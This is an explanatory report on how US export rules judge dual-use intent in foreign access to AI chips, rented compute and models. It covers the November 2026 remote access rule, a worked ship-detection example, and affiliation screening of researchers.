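# Assessing Dual-Use Intent in Foreign Access to AI Compute and Models

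## What is being accessed, and what has to be judged

AI chips, computing power and AI models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A processor that trains a translation program can also train one that sorts radar returns. So when a foreign company, university or researcher asks for access, somebody has to judge what the access is for. Sometimes a government official does this when deciding on an export licence, but more often the supplier does. The supplier may be a chip maker, data centre operator, supercomputing centre or model developer.

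American rules matter most because US firms design most advanced chips and the rules still apply to the chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, regulates dual-use exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations cover US-origin goods anywhere in the world and, as BIS's *Part 734* sets out, some foreign-made goods that derive from US technology.

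### The forms of access

Buying the chips outright gives a user the most freedom. The seller knows who ordered the chips, who paid, how many were shipped and where they went, but sees almost nothing after delivery. The buyer can run any program, move the machines to another building or resell them. The seller's only remaining leverage is that the buyer still needs repairs, software updates and future orders. Those dealings can also give the seller information about the buyer. BIS's *Part 732*, a step-by-step guide for exporters, includes among its warning signs a customer who declines routine installation or maintenance, and a request to service a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use.

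Rented chips stay in the operator's building. The customer logs in over a network, loads its own programs and data, and pays for the time. Lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as "using the computing power of chips housed in another company's data center". The operator knows the account holder, the number of chips and the hours, and can measure network traffic and power draw. It does not normally read the customer's data, which the customer may have encrypted. It can cut the customer off within minutes, which a hardware seller cannot do. BIS used to advise that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Its remote access rule of November 2026 ended that position for large amounts of AI computing.

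Centres that run public research supercomputers usually allocate time by application rather than by price. A team submits a proposal, other scientists review it, and the centre grants a number of hours to named people. This gives the centre a scientific account of the project and the names of the people on it, which a commercial operator seldom gets. The centre can also end the allocation if the work departs from the proposal, but day to day it sees only jobs in a queue.

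A user of a hosted model has no direct access to the chips or to the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The user sends text or images to the provider's servers and gets an answer back. The provider can record every request and answer, refuse individual requests, and close the account. It sees more of the content than any other supplier, but it does not see what the user does with the answers, and a determined user can spread one project over several accounts or go through a reseller.

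By contrast, a developer that posts weights for anyone to download may be able to count the downloads, but it cannot see what the model does on someone else's machine or recall the copies. If the licence forbids military use, the developer can enforce that clause only by suing. Export law offers little help, because BIS excludes published information and software from the EAR. A wider US rule of January 2025 included a control on unpublished model weights, but BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and removed the weights control in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

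Outside evaluators are government institutes, companies and academics who test a model for dangerous abilities, often before its release and sometimes with its safety filters off. The developer knows who they are, has a contract with them and can watch their sessions. But a good evaluator asks the model for the same help an attacker would want, so the developer can infer very little about an evaluator's purpose from their requests, even though it can learn a good deal about an ordinary user that way.

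### An invented request

Suppose a foreign university team, partly funded by a company, asks to use 1,000 H100 chips, data-centre processors from the US firm Nvidia, for three months. The team wants to train a model that finds ships in satellite images. It says harbour authorities would use the model to see which ships are queuing outside the port, and rescue services would use it to find boats that have lost contact.

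The same model could help a navy target ships. For each image it returns a list of positions, perhaps with a size, a heading and a type for each ship. A port planner uses this list to assign berths, but a naval staff could use it to find a destroyer and pass its position to a missile battery. The rescue purpose increases the overlap. Large merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, so a rescue model mainly needs to find vessels that are not broadcasting, and these often include warships. A navy would still have to add fresh images, a fast link to whoever fires, and labelled pictures of warships for further training, but these are mostly separate from the model itself.

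Even civilian customers can be hard to separate from military ones. For exports of encryption and cybersecurity items, BIS's *Part 772* divides foreign government users into "less sensitive" and "more sensitive". Weather services, fisheries agencies and post offices are less sensitive. The more sensitive list includes port authorities, and it puts coast guards in the same entry as the armed forces. These lists do not govern AI chips, but they show that sea rescue may be closely tied to the military, depending on which agency carries it out in a given country.

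The size of the request also needs explaining. A thousand chips for three months comes to about 2.2 million chip-hours, far more than an ordinary ship detector needs. Training a large general model of satellite imagery, which the team would then adapt to ships, might use that much. This would be a respectable scientific plan, but the resulting model would also be able to find many things besides ships.

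### Capability, end use, intent and diversion

Arguments over a request like this tend to run four things together.

Capability is what the user could do with the access. It depends on the chips, but also on data, skill and the system around the model, so the same 1,000 chips give a laboratory with a satellite feed different capabilities from a laboratory without one. End use is what the user actually does, such as training the detector and running it for the port. Intent is what the user means to do, a fact about people's minds at the time they ask for access. Diversion occurs when the item or service passes from its approved user or use to another, so it concerns what other people do later.

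Intent and end use can easily differ. The team may be honest in March about working on port traffic, then take a naval contract in September. The supplier would have judged its intent correctly, but the end use would still have changed. Or the team may only ever do port work, while the company that paid part of the bill takes a copy of the weights and sells it to a defence contractor. Interviewing the researchers would not have revealed this, because they neither planned the sale nor knew about it. Conversely, a team that fully intends to serve its navy may lack the images to do so.

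Capability, end use and diversion call for different remedies. A cap on the number of chips limits capability but does not affect the purpose of the work. Conditions and monitoring can address end use, but only while the supplier has some view of it. To guard against diversion, a supplier needs to know who else can access the results, which depends more on contracts, ownership and security than on the science.

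A developer's intent leaves some traces in the training data, according to Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Developers have to sort and label raw data before a model can learn from it, and their choices reflect the abilities they want the model to have. In the ship case, a single label, "vessel", would be consistent with harbour use, but separate labels for frigates and destroyers would need explaining. This is probably the best direct evidence of purpose, but the operator of a rented data centre does not normally get to see it. Brockmann also cautions that models built for a wide variety of uses can still end up in military systems. In those cases, the training data would not reveal a military purpose.

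### What the law looks at instead

Under the EAR, officials and suppliers rarely have to decide what a customer intends. An export licence is permission from BIS for a particular export or other regulated activity. Whether an exporter needs one depends on five facts that BIS lists: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item (a freight forwarder does not count). The end use is what that person will do with it.

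The supplier's mental state matters most in this system. A supplier breaks the rules by going ahead with "knowledge" of a forbidden end use or end user, and BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is so. BIS will infer that awareness if the supplier consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids finding out, so a company cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask.

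In practice, a supplier has to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which means finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Under BIS's guidance, the supplier looks for red flags, which are signs of possible diversion or forbidden use. Published examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who pays cash for something that people normally finance, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. If there are no red flags, the supplier may rely on what the customer has told it and has no general duty to "go behind" the customer's account. If there is one, the supplier must inquire and then reassess all the information. The sale can go ahead if the customer has a good explanation. Otherwise, the supplier should either drop the deal or put the facts before BIS, for instance in a licence application.

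The weakness is that a customer who lies competently, and whose order looks normal, may raise no flag. An order for AI chips from a remote-sensing laboratory looks normal. The number of chips might prompt a question, since an order out of proportion to the buyer's needs is on BIS's list. Vagueness about the company behind the grant might also prompt one.

Nobody can inspect intent, so the rules use proxies, which are facts that a supplier can check and that people assume are correlated with intent.

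Nationality is the oldest of them. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the exporting country, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. BIS does not count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. The rule can therefore cover one doctoral student but not a colleague of the same nationality who holds a green card.

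Several chip rules also apply to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the company itself operates. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

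Affiliation is a narrower question. The Entity List names particular organisations, including some research institutes, that may not receive controlled items without a licence. Whether a listing should also cover a listed organisation's subsidiaries is still disputed. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes a rule that extended listings to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS put the rule into force in September 2025 and suspended it in November.

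A stated purpose is easy to collect, but its value depends on what happens to someone who lies about it. Quantity is harder to fake. In KEI's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, ChangHee Kim, a specialist in trade compliance, argues for a "compute quota", a limit on the computing that one actor may use over time. He compares 100 processors running for six months with the same 100 running for two days of tests, where the hardware is identical but the result is very different. He concedes that computing power is not a universal measure of risk, because data, expertise and the setting in which a model runs also matter. The November 2026 rule also sets a quantity threshold, which for D:5 companies equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The ship team's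 request exceeds that threshold.

The rules mention intent explicitly in some places, notably in the exemption for fundamental research. BIS defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The EAR generally does not cover technology and software from such research if the researchers intend to publish them. According to a briefing for university lawyers on Mondaq, a legal news site, the exemption generally allows collaboration even with nationals of countries of concern. When a project falls outside the exemption, the need for a licence may depend on the technology and on the recipient's nationality, institution and planned use, so proxies for intent become relevant again.

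Whether the ship team's work fits the definition depends largely on its contract with the sponsoring company. If the company can stop publication to protect its business, the work no longer fits. The exemption covers only information and software, so it would not apply to an order of chips even if the work fit the definition.

Other countries' laws follow the same general pattern of lists of controlled items plus "catch-all" clauses for unlisted ones. The international standard for the military catch-all is narrow. Brockmann describes it as covering unlisted software and technology for military end use in destinations under a United Nations arms embargo, and many destinations that worry Washington are not under one. He also notes that states have never agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to need especially strict control. Even an official who knew exactly what the ship team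 was planning would therefore still have to judge whether it was the kind of thing to stop.

### Four positions

People who work on this problem disagree about which evidence should decide a request for access. Some would judge by who the user is, because they think the country, owners and institution behind a request are a better guide than anything the user says. Others would judge each declared use on its merits and attach conditions to the approval. A third group would monitor what the user does after getting access, for example by workload classification, which means inferring the kind of computation from signals such as chip use and power draw. Still others oppose all three approaches and would keep access open unless somebody can show a specific harm.

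Much of the disagreement is about values, such as how much science and trade a country should give up for a given gain in security. But evidence can help answer three factual questions. The first is whether activity can reveal purpose. If a port model and a targeting model look alike from outside, monitoring will not tell them apart. The second is how often civilian access reaches armed forces. Refusing access to entire countries makes sense if this is common but is hard to defend if it is rare. The third is whether refusal keeps the capability away, or whether the team trains the same model six months later on someone else's chips.

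## Judging by country and ownership

Someone who judges by country and ownership could decide the ship-detection request without reading the research plan. They would ask where the university is, where its corporate sponsor is headquartered, and who ultimately owns the sponsor. If the answers led to China or another country under a US arms embargo, the plans for port traffic would matter little to them.

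Defenders of this approach mostly have China in mind, and their argument does not depend on anyone lying. A Chinese company may sincerely want to help harbours, but its promise to an American supplier does not bind its government, which may be able to order it to hand over the finished model. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military research, industry and procurement, strengthens this concern. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the policy as a way to keep the best commercial AI in China available to the armed forces, and concludes that export controls therefore cannot effectively single out the military. BIS cited the same policy in explaining its 2023 chip rules. How often commercial work actually reaches the armed forces is a separate, factual question.

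A buyer's plans can change after a supplier approves its request, which strengthens the case for judging by country and ownership. The buyer keeps its chips for years and can keep a trained model indefinitely. A test of intent at the start would not catch the ship team's later naval contract. Owners change too, but less often than plans do, and the sale of a company is usually documented.

Ownership is also easier to check than purpose. Companies file accounts and register their directors, and a sales clerk can look these up, but there is no such register of purposes. This matters because the people who apply the rules mostly work for chip sellers and data centres and have no access to intelligence reports. Two clerks with the same documents should agree on where a customer has its headquarters, even when scientists could easily disagree about whether the customer's ship detector is a civilian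 project.

### From chips to rented computing, 2022 to 2026

US rules on computing power came to depend on ownership in stages. On 7 October 2022 BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, aimed mainly at China. These controls depended largely on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could not import the chips without a licence, but its subsidiary in another country often still could.

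BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) revised the 2022 controls. From November 2023, an exporter needed a licence to supply advanced chips to an organisation headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the organisation itself was located. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* locates this headquarters test in section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. The rule covered exports "for" such an entity, and lawyers would later argue over that word. Many companies at the time read it as allowing rentals, and Chinese customers who could not buy the chips rented them in other countries, often in Southeast Asia.

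In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS went much further. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and set quotas for many of them. SIA (2025), the trade association of the US semiconductor industry, complained that the rule covered a vast array of mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

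At the same time, BIS issued guidance warning chip suppliers about data centres that train AI models for parties based in D:5 countries. An exporter could need a licence for such a sale if it knew that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also listed red flags and advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The location of the customer's headquarters was thus a reason for closer scrutiny, but the need for a licence still depended on what the model was for.

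When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could wonder whether it had also stopped enforcing the 2023 headquarters test, because the rule had moved part of that test to a different section. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS confirmed a year later, in guidance of 31 May 2026, that the test had stayed fully in force since November 2023.

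The rules on renting compute were still unsettled. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, traces BIS's advice that the EAR did not cover renting to opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The bill of that name would amend the statute behind BIS's rules to let the agency clearly regulate remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republican and two Democratic senators behind the Senate version. The Senate had not passed the bill by November.

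The two texts differ considerably in scope. The Senate text covers only the rental of basic infrastructure, so it would apply to a Chinese company that rented bare machines to train a model, but not if the company trained the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. IAPS recommends that the Senate add managed platforms. The House text appears to extend to ordinary software services, which IAPS notes could give BIS power over access to hosted models as well. Like the BIS rules, the Senate text identifies its targets by country. They are governments, organisations and people connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea.

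### The remote access rule

BIS acted before Congress did, releasing *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) in mid-November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

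The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for what older documents called "artificial intelligence". It applies to existing categories of advanced chips, and a model does not have to exceed human intelligence to be an "SI model".

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to or for certain companies. Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, roughly operations per second weighted by number length. The companies covered are those that meet the same headquarters and ultimate-parent test as in 2023. The customer's business and declared purpose do not affect whether a licence is needed, with one exception for recommender systems.

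Section 744.24 applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. It doesn't cover centres inside the country because their chips haven't been exported, as a commentary in the National Law Review (2026) points out. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 processors in Texas without triggering the rule, but not in Norway. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as an attempt to bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export control.

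According to WilmerHale, BIS applies the threshold to the combined access that all covered companies receive at a data centre, so ten Chinese customers with 100 processors each could push an operator over it even if none came near it alone. BIS also adds up "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by putting half of the machines in another building. On this definition, two unconnected operators would count separately. A customer might rent from both, but it would struggle to train a single large model across the two sites because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

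The rules also cover later changes of use. If an operator in Norway buys chips for local banks and two years later rents most of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the switch as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs its own authorisation even though no machine has moved. The duty falls on whoever holds the hardware, even if they had no part in importing it, and WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres that US companies run abroad. The EAR normally disregards a small share of US content in foreign-made goods, but foreign manufacturers that build the chips into their own products cannot use that allowance if they know of a forbidden use anywhere along the supply chain.

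Under BIS's general guidance, a supplier who sees no red flag can rely on the customer's account. Under this rule, a seller who wants to show that it lacked "knowledge" must obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the centre's customers. If the operator refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the matter first. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), the seller must also tell the buyer that switching to restricted rentals later will require BIS's permission.

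Operators that already rented large amounts of computing to covered companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster quotes the rule's warning that those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". The legal basis for this warning is less clear, because, as WilmerHale notes, BIS does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

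BIS will decide applications case by case, with no presumption for or against the applicant and no licence exceptions. It treats purchases by the same companies more strictly. A rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January kept a presumption of denial for chip exports to D:5-headquartered companies located in other countries. A Chinese firm in Malaysia is therefore almost certain to be refused if it wants to buy the processors, but could be approved to rent them. One could defend the difference by arguing that an operator can cut off a tenant's access. Ownership determines whether BIS must review a deal, but case-by-case review also lets officials consider its purpose, so the declared use may affect the outcome.

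Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use, because BIS thinks chips are likely to leak through these countries. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Applications from these countries also get case-by-case review, in which BIS considers US security and foreign policy, how well the country runs its own export controls, and how far it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce may add countries after consulting other officials.

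Law firms disagree about whether the United Arab Emirates is one of the newly added countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes it, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities. The rule's own summary names only the other five, as do WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and A&O Shearman. This may be partly because exports to the Emirates already needed a licence. The Emirates belonged to Country Group D:4, which BIS brought under its chip controls in 2023, and Morrison Foerster says the new rule restores the earlier requirements for that group. Five is therefore the safer count of newly added countries, but that does not mean sellers can ship chips to the Emirates freely.

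### How much computing the threshold allows

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 758 chips.

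It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The National Law Review commentary estimates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed it, as would 223 of the later B300s. Five full racks of B200s are enough. The Diffusion Rule had let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, and the new limit is less than half that. It is also far below the 10 megawatts in the May 2025 guidance, since 758 H100s need about one megawatt if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

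What could a customer train with that much? At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 per cent utilisation the rate falls to 3 × 10^17. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

3 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

For comparison, Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. That is about sixteen times as much, and a data centre at the threshold would need roughly four years to match it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model with much less compute later that year. It reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which are H100s with slower connections between chips. A data centre at the threshold would need about five months for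 a run of that size. Frontier developers have since moved on to larger runs, so the gap between the threshold and the frontier has grown.

BIS says it is concerned about the training of "advanced SI models", and the limit is low by that measure. WilmerHale also calls it low, but there are reasons to keep it there. A customer can keep the chips for longer than 90 days, and a full year at the threshold yields about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. Training in 8-bit numbers can nearly double that total. Most models that would help a navy, such as a ship detector, are also much smaller than frontier models. But if small models are dangerous in the wrong hands, that is a reason for an even lower limit, because the rule does not restrict 700 H100s, which are more than enough to train them.

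The threshold also measures speed, regardless of how long the customer keeps the machines. Under section 744.24, a customer that wants 1,000 H100s for 90 days could take 750 for 120 days, do the same amount of work, and stay just below the limit. ChangHee Kim's compute quota would instead count total computing over time.

### The ship team under the rule

The ship team wants 1,000 H100s, or about 15.8 million TPP, which is large enough to need a licence, depending on the university, the sponsor and the data centre.

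The first case is a Chinese university that wants to rent the processors from an operator in Norway and pays for them itself. Section 744.24 refers to "companies", and it is unclear whether that includes a university. In ordinary English it does not. The headquarters test of 2023 uses "entity", a broader word that would naturally include a university, so one can argue that BIS chose "companies" deliberately. On the other hand, BIS wants to stop actors in these countries from training advanced models, and Chinese universities train models. Holland & Knight uses "companies" and "entities" interchangeably when it describes the provision. A cautious operator would probably refuse the rental or consult BIS, since it would bear the penalty for guessing wrong.

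The older test could apply to the university even if the new one does not. BIS now reads the 2023 wording to cover a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is an entity of concern, meaning a user that takes more than half of the data centre's total computing. If the university uses 1,000 chips, it crosses that line if the Norwegian operator has 1,500 in total, but not if the operator has 10,000.

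If the university and its team were Brazilian and the sponsor were a Chinese shipping company, the rule could still apply, because it covers computing "to or for" the listed companies. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble extends this to a customer outside D:5 that trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. The project would therefore need a licence if the sponsor got a copy of the weights, but perhaps not if the sponsor were only named in the acknowledgements. The operator would have to read the grant agreement to find out, and the chip seller would have to learn enough from the operator to know that the agreement had been checked.

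Finally, suppose that both the university and the sponsor are Brazilian, the processors are in Norway, and the sponsor builds targeting systems for the Brazilian navy. Section 744.24 does not apply. Other parts of the EAR concern military uses, but this team passes the headquarters test, while a Chinese port authority that wants to manage its queue of container ships fails it. The test depends on which states have power over the user, regardless of whether the work is military.

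### An exclusion based on use

The customer's use does matter in one part of the rule. A foreign data centre may exceed the threshold without a licence if the computing serves only a "commercial recommender system", a program that selects which products a shopper sees or which video comes next. Under BIS's definition, the tool must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for sorting or recommending what a business offers its users, and it must base its results on users' behaviour, their past purchases, or features of the items. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS.

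BIS excludes these functions because, it says, they do not pose the same threat to national security. That may well be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument for judging by ownership. If a Chinese company's promise of civilian use gives little assurance because its state can direct it, the same is true of its promise to run only a shopping feed. The chips that rank products this month can train another model next month. By excluding these functions, BIS accepts that some uses are safe enough to allow whoever the owner is, and that somebody can check them.

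They are hard to check. An operator that rents out bare machines does not normally see the customer's programs, but because the exclusion contains the word "exclusively", the operator must vouch both for what the programs do and that they do nothing else. A retailer that trained its product rankings in the daytime and a customer-service chatbot at night would not qualify. Nor would an advertising system that both selected the advertisement and wrote a new version of it for each viewer. Commercial systems increasingly mix the two functions, so BIS will probably have trouble applying the boundary.

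The ship detector does not benefit from any of this because, although it does not generate content, it does not suggest anything commercial either. A Chinese video app can have 5,000 H100s without a licence, but a sea-rescue project at a Chinese state company cannot have 1,000. The difference may reflect how easily a navy could use a ship detector. But that is a judgement about use, which BIS made for one class of civilian software and declined to make for any other outside the licensing process.

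### Disputes over authority and ownership

Lawyers mainly doubt whether BIS had the power to make the rule. The agency's earlier advice on computing services suggests that it did not. WilmerHale also points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought Congress had to change the statute to give it this power. Congress has not done so.

BIS has a reasonable answer for new shipments. Section 744.24 requires a licence to export a chip, which is a commodity, and export law has long made licences depend on what a foreign buyer will do with the goods. On that view, BIS is regulating hardware and has only added rental to the list of end uses. The answer is weaker for chips already in place. The EAR defines a transfer within a country to include a change of end use, which gives BIS some support. But when an operator signs a new tenant and nothing else happens,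 only the service is left to regulate. The difficulty is greater for the 90-day demand, because it applies to arrangements that began before the rule existed.

BIS has also claimed that many of these rentals were already unlawful. In its preamble, it says the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered both direct recipients and exports on behalf of an entity of concern, including cases where such an entity remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. BIS says companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", which means reporting themselves in the hope of a lighter penalty.

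The National Law Review commentary ridicules the idea that the prohibition had existed unnoticed since 2023, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". The sequence of documents supports the critics. BIS had said for years that computing services were outside the EAR. Its May 2026 guidance, as Greenberg Traurig summarises it, dealt with organisations "receiving the items", and a company that rents computing time does not receive the hardware.

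The claim is narrower than it first sounds, and the new rule is not redundant even if BIS is right about the past. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rented 2,000 of them to Chinese companies would not have failed the older test, even on BIS's reading, because 2,000 is only a fifth of its chips. It does need a licence under the new test. A small centre that rented all of its 400 H100s to one Chinese company stays under the new threshold but fails the older test, which has no minimum size. An operator therefore has to check itself against both tests.

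Ownership may also be harder to establish than the case for this approach assumes. A listed company in Shanghai is easy to look up, but a holding company in an offshore centre may have no public list of shareholders, and its shareholders may be nominees or funds. BIS expects data centres to look for "direct or indirect ownership or control", and control is much vaguer than ownership. A Chinese investor with a tenth of the shares might have no influence, or might be able to veto every major decision. The suspended Affiliates Rule set a threshold of half the shares. BIS says it wants to prevent evasion "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", which is a good reason for a broad phrase, but it means a clerk has to judge who controls a company instead of just looking up who owns it.

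The checks also depend on several parties. The chip seller relies on information from the data centre, the data centre relies on information from its customers, and the customers may be training models for someone else. A false statement at any point can pass up the chain unnoticed. Defenders can reply that the rule does not need to catch everyone. Missing information counts against the seller, so an operator that refuses to identify its tenants will have trouble buying chips. A customer that hides its parent company has to forge records, which investigators can later find and use as evidence. A customer that misstates its purpose leaves no such trail, since it can always say that its plans changed. Ownership is still easier to check than purpose, though by a smaller margin than if the rule had stopped at the registered headquarters.

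Even with perfect records, the choice of countries would remain a problem. BIS borrowed Country Group D:5 from its arms-embargo rules, and the list was not designed to identify states that can commandeer a company's AI models. The argument about military-civil fusion was made about China. It applies to Russia and Iran to some degree, but hardly to Somalia. Somali companies are also unlikely to rent 758 H100s.

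## Judging researchers by their affiliations

A company usually has one ultimate parent, but a researcher can have ties to many institutions through degrees, jobs, funding and co-authored papers. Universities, research funders, visa offices and public computing centres consider these ties when they decide whether to let someone join a project, enter a country or use a computing system.

The same reasoning applies to researchers as to companies. A visiting scientist on leave from a military academy, however honest, will return to an employer that sets her next task. But with people, someone has to decide which ties count, how old they can be, and whether the subject of the research matters. Governments have answered these questions quite differently.

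### A grant review, step by step

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, publishes one of the more detailed procedures. Its decision matrix (Department of War, 2026) applies to fundamental research projects that the department has already selected for a possible award.

The review starts with disclosure, in which the university names the people essential to the project and they declare their posts and funding. GAO's *Research Security* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the five federal agencies that spend most on outside research all ask for biographical details, other sources of financial support, and a certificate that key people are not involved with prohibited organisations. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation (NSF) check the forms against public and commercial data. NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) do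 so only when somebody reports or suspects a problem.

Reviewers then compare the disclosed employers, funders and partners with 13 government lists. The previous year's matrix used only four, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026). The 13 include the Entity List, several sanctions lists and a list of Chinese military companies. The list aimed at universities is named after Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. Its latest edition, from July 2026, names 130 institutions, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) notes that the July update added prominent civilian universities.

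The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes some institutions in full and only parts of others. It lists the whole of the Dalian Naval Academy and of large general universities such as Fudan, Sichuan and Moscow State. But it lists only a defence laboratory at Shenzhen University and a centre for international security and strategy at Tsinghua, one of China's leading universities in AI. A literature professor at Fudan therefore works for an institution on this list, but a machine-learning professor at Tsinghua does not.

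Reviewers then weigh their findings in four categories: foreign talent programmes, funding, patents and listed bodies. Two findings rule out an award. The first is current participation in a "malign" talent programme, which typically pays researchers on conditions such as hiding the relationship or handing over unpublished work. The second is collaboration on the proposed project with a listed body or any of its employees, although an assistant secretary can waive the ban on listed universities case by case.

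Older or looser ties lead to conditions on a grant, which the Pentagon calls mitigation. These ties include funding from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, a former post at a listed body, and a paper written with someone who works at one. Only the past five years count, down from ten in the 2025 matrix. "Affiliation" includes unpaid, visiting, honorary and postdoctoral positions, but not being a student. Co-authorship can trigger conditions but cannot by itself justify refusing the grant. Hogan Lovells points out that this is still a burden on universities, because modern papers have many authors and some contribute very little.

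The last step is approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Caltech says conditions may require its researchers to report all international travel, explain how they share results, or give up funding from organisations in countries of concern. Sometimes the funder forbids them to share results before publication. If they accept that condition, the project could lose its export exemption for fundamental research. Outright refusals come mainly from the Army Research Laboratory.

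None of the four headings concerns the subject of the research. A number theorist and a missile engineer with identical careers would get the same initial result, although officials can consider the subject when they choose the conditions. NSF has tried to fill this gap with a process called TRUST, which includes a review of a technology's possible national security applications. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore, NSF began with quantum proposals in fiscal year 2025 and planned to extend the process later to other key technologies.

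Universities also use the government's lists in their own decisions. NC State's *Research Security* describes checking the Section 1286 list when the university reviews sponsored research or a staff member's outside work.

### How the schemes differ

Other governments, and other parts of the US government, use the same raw material in different ways.

| Scheme | Whom it covers | Which ties count | Whether the field matters |
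|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1286 list and Pentagon grant review | Key people on Pentagon-funded fundamental research | Current collaboration with a listed body bars an award; ties from the past five years bring conditions | Only in the choice of conditions |
| US Proclamation 10043 | Chinese nationals seeking student or exchange visas for graduate study or research | Current funding from, or any past or present study or work at, a body that supports military-civil fusion | Yes, officials can exempt harmless fields |
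| UK Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) | Most non-European nationals, with exceptions such as Americans and Japanese, in sensitive subjects | No public list; officials assess the applicant's background | Yes, it decides who must apply |
| Canada's policy on sensitive research and affiliations | Researchers on federal grant applications | Current affiliation with, or support from, a named organisation | Yes, the project must aim to advance a listed technology |
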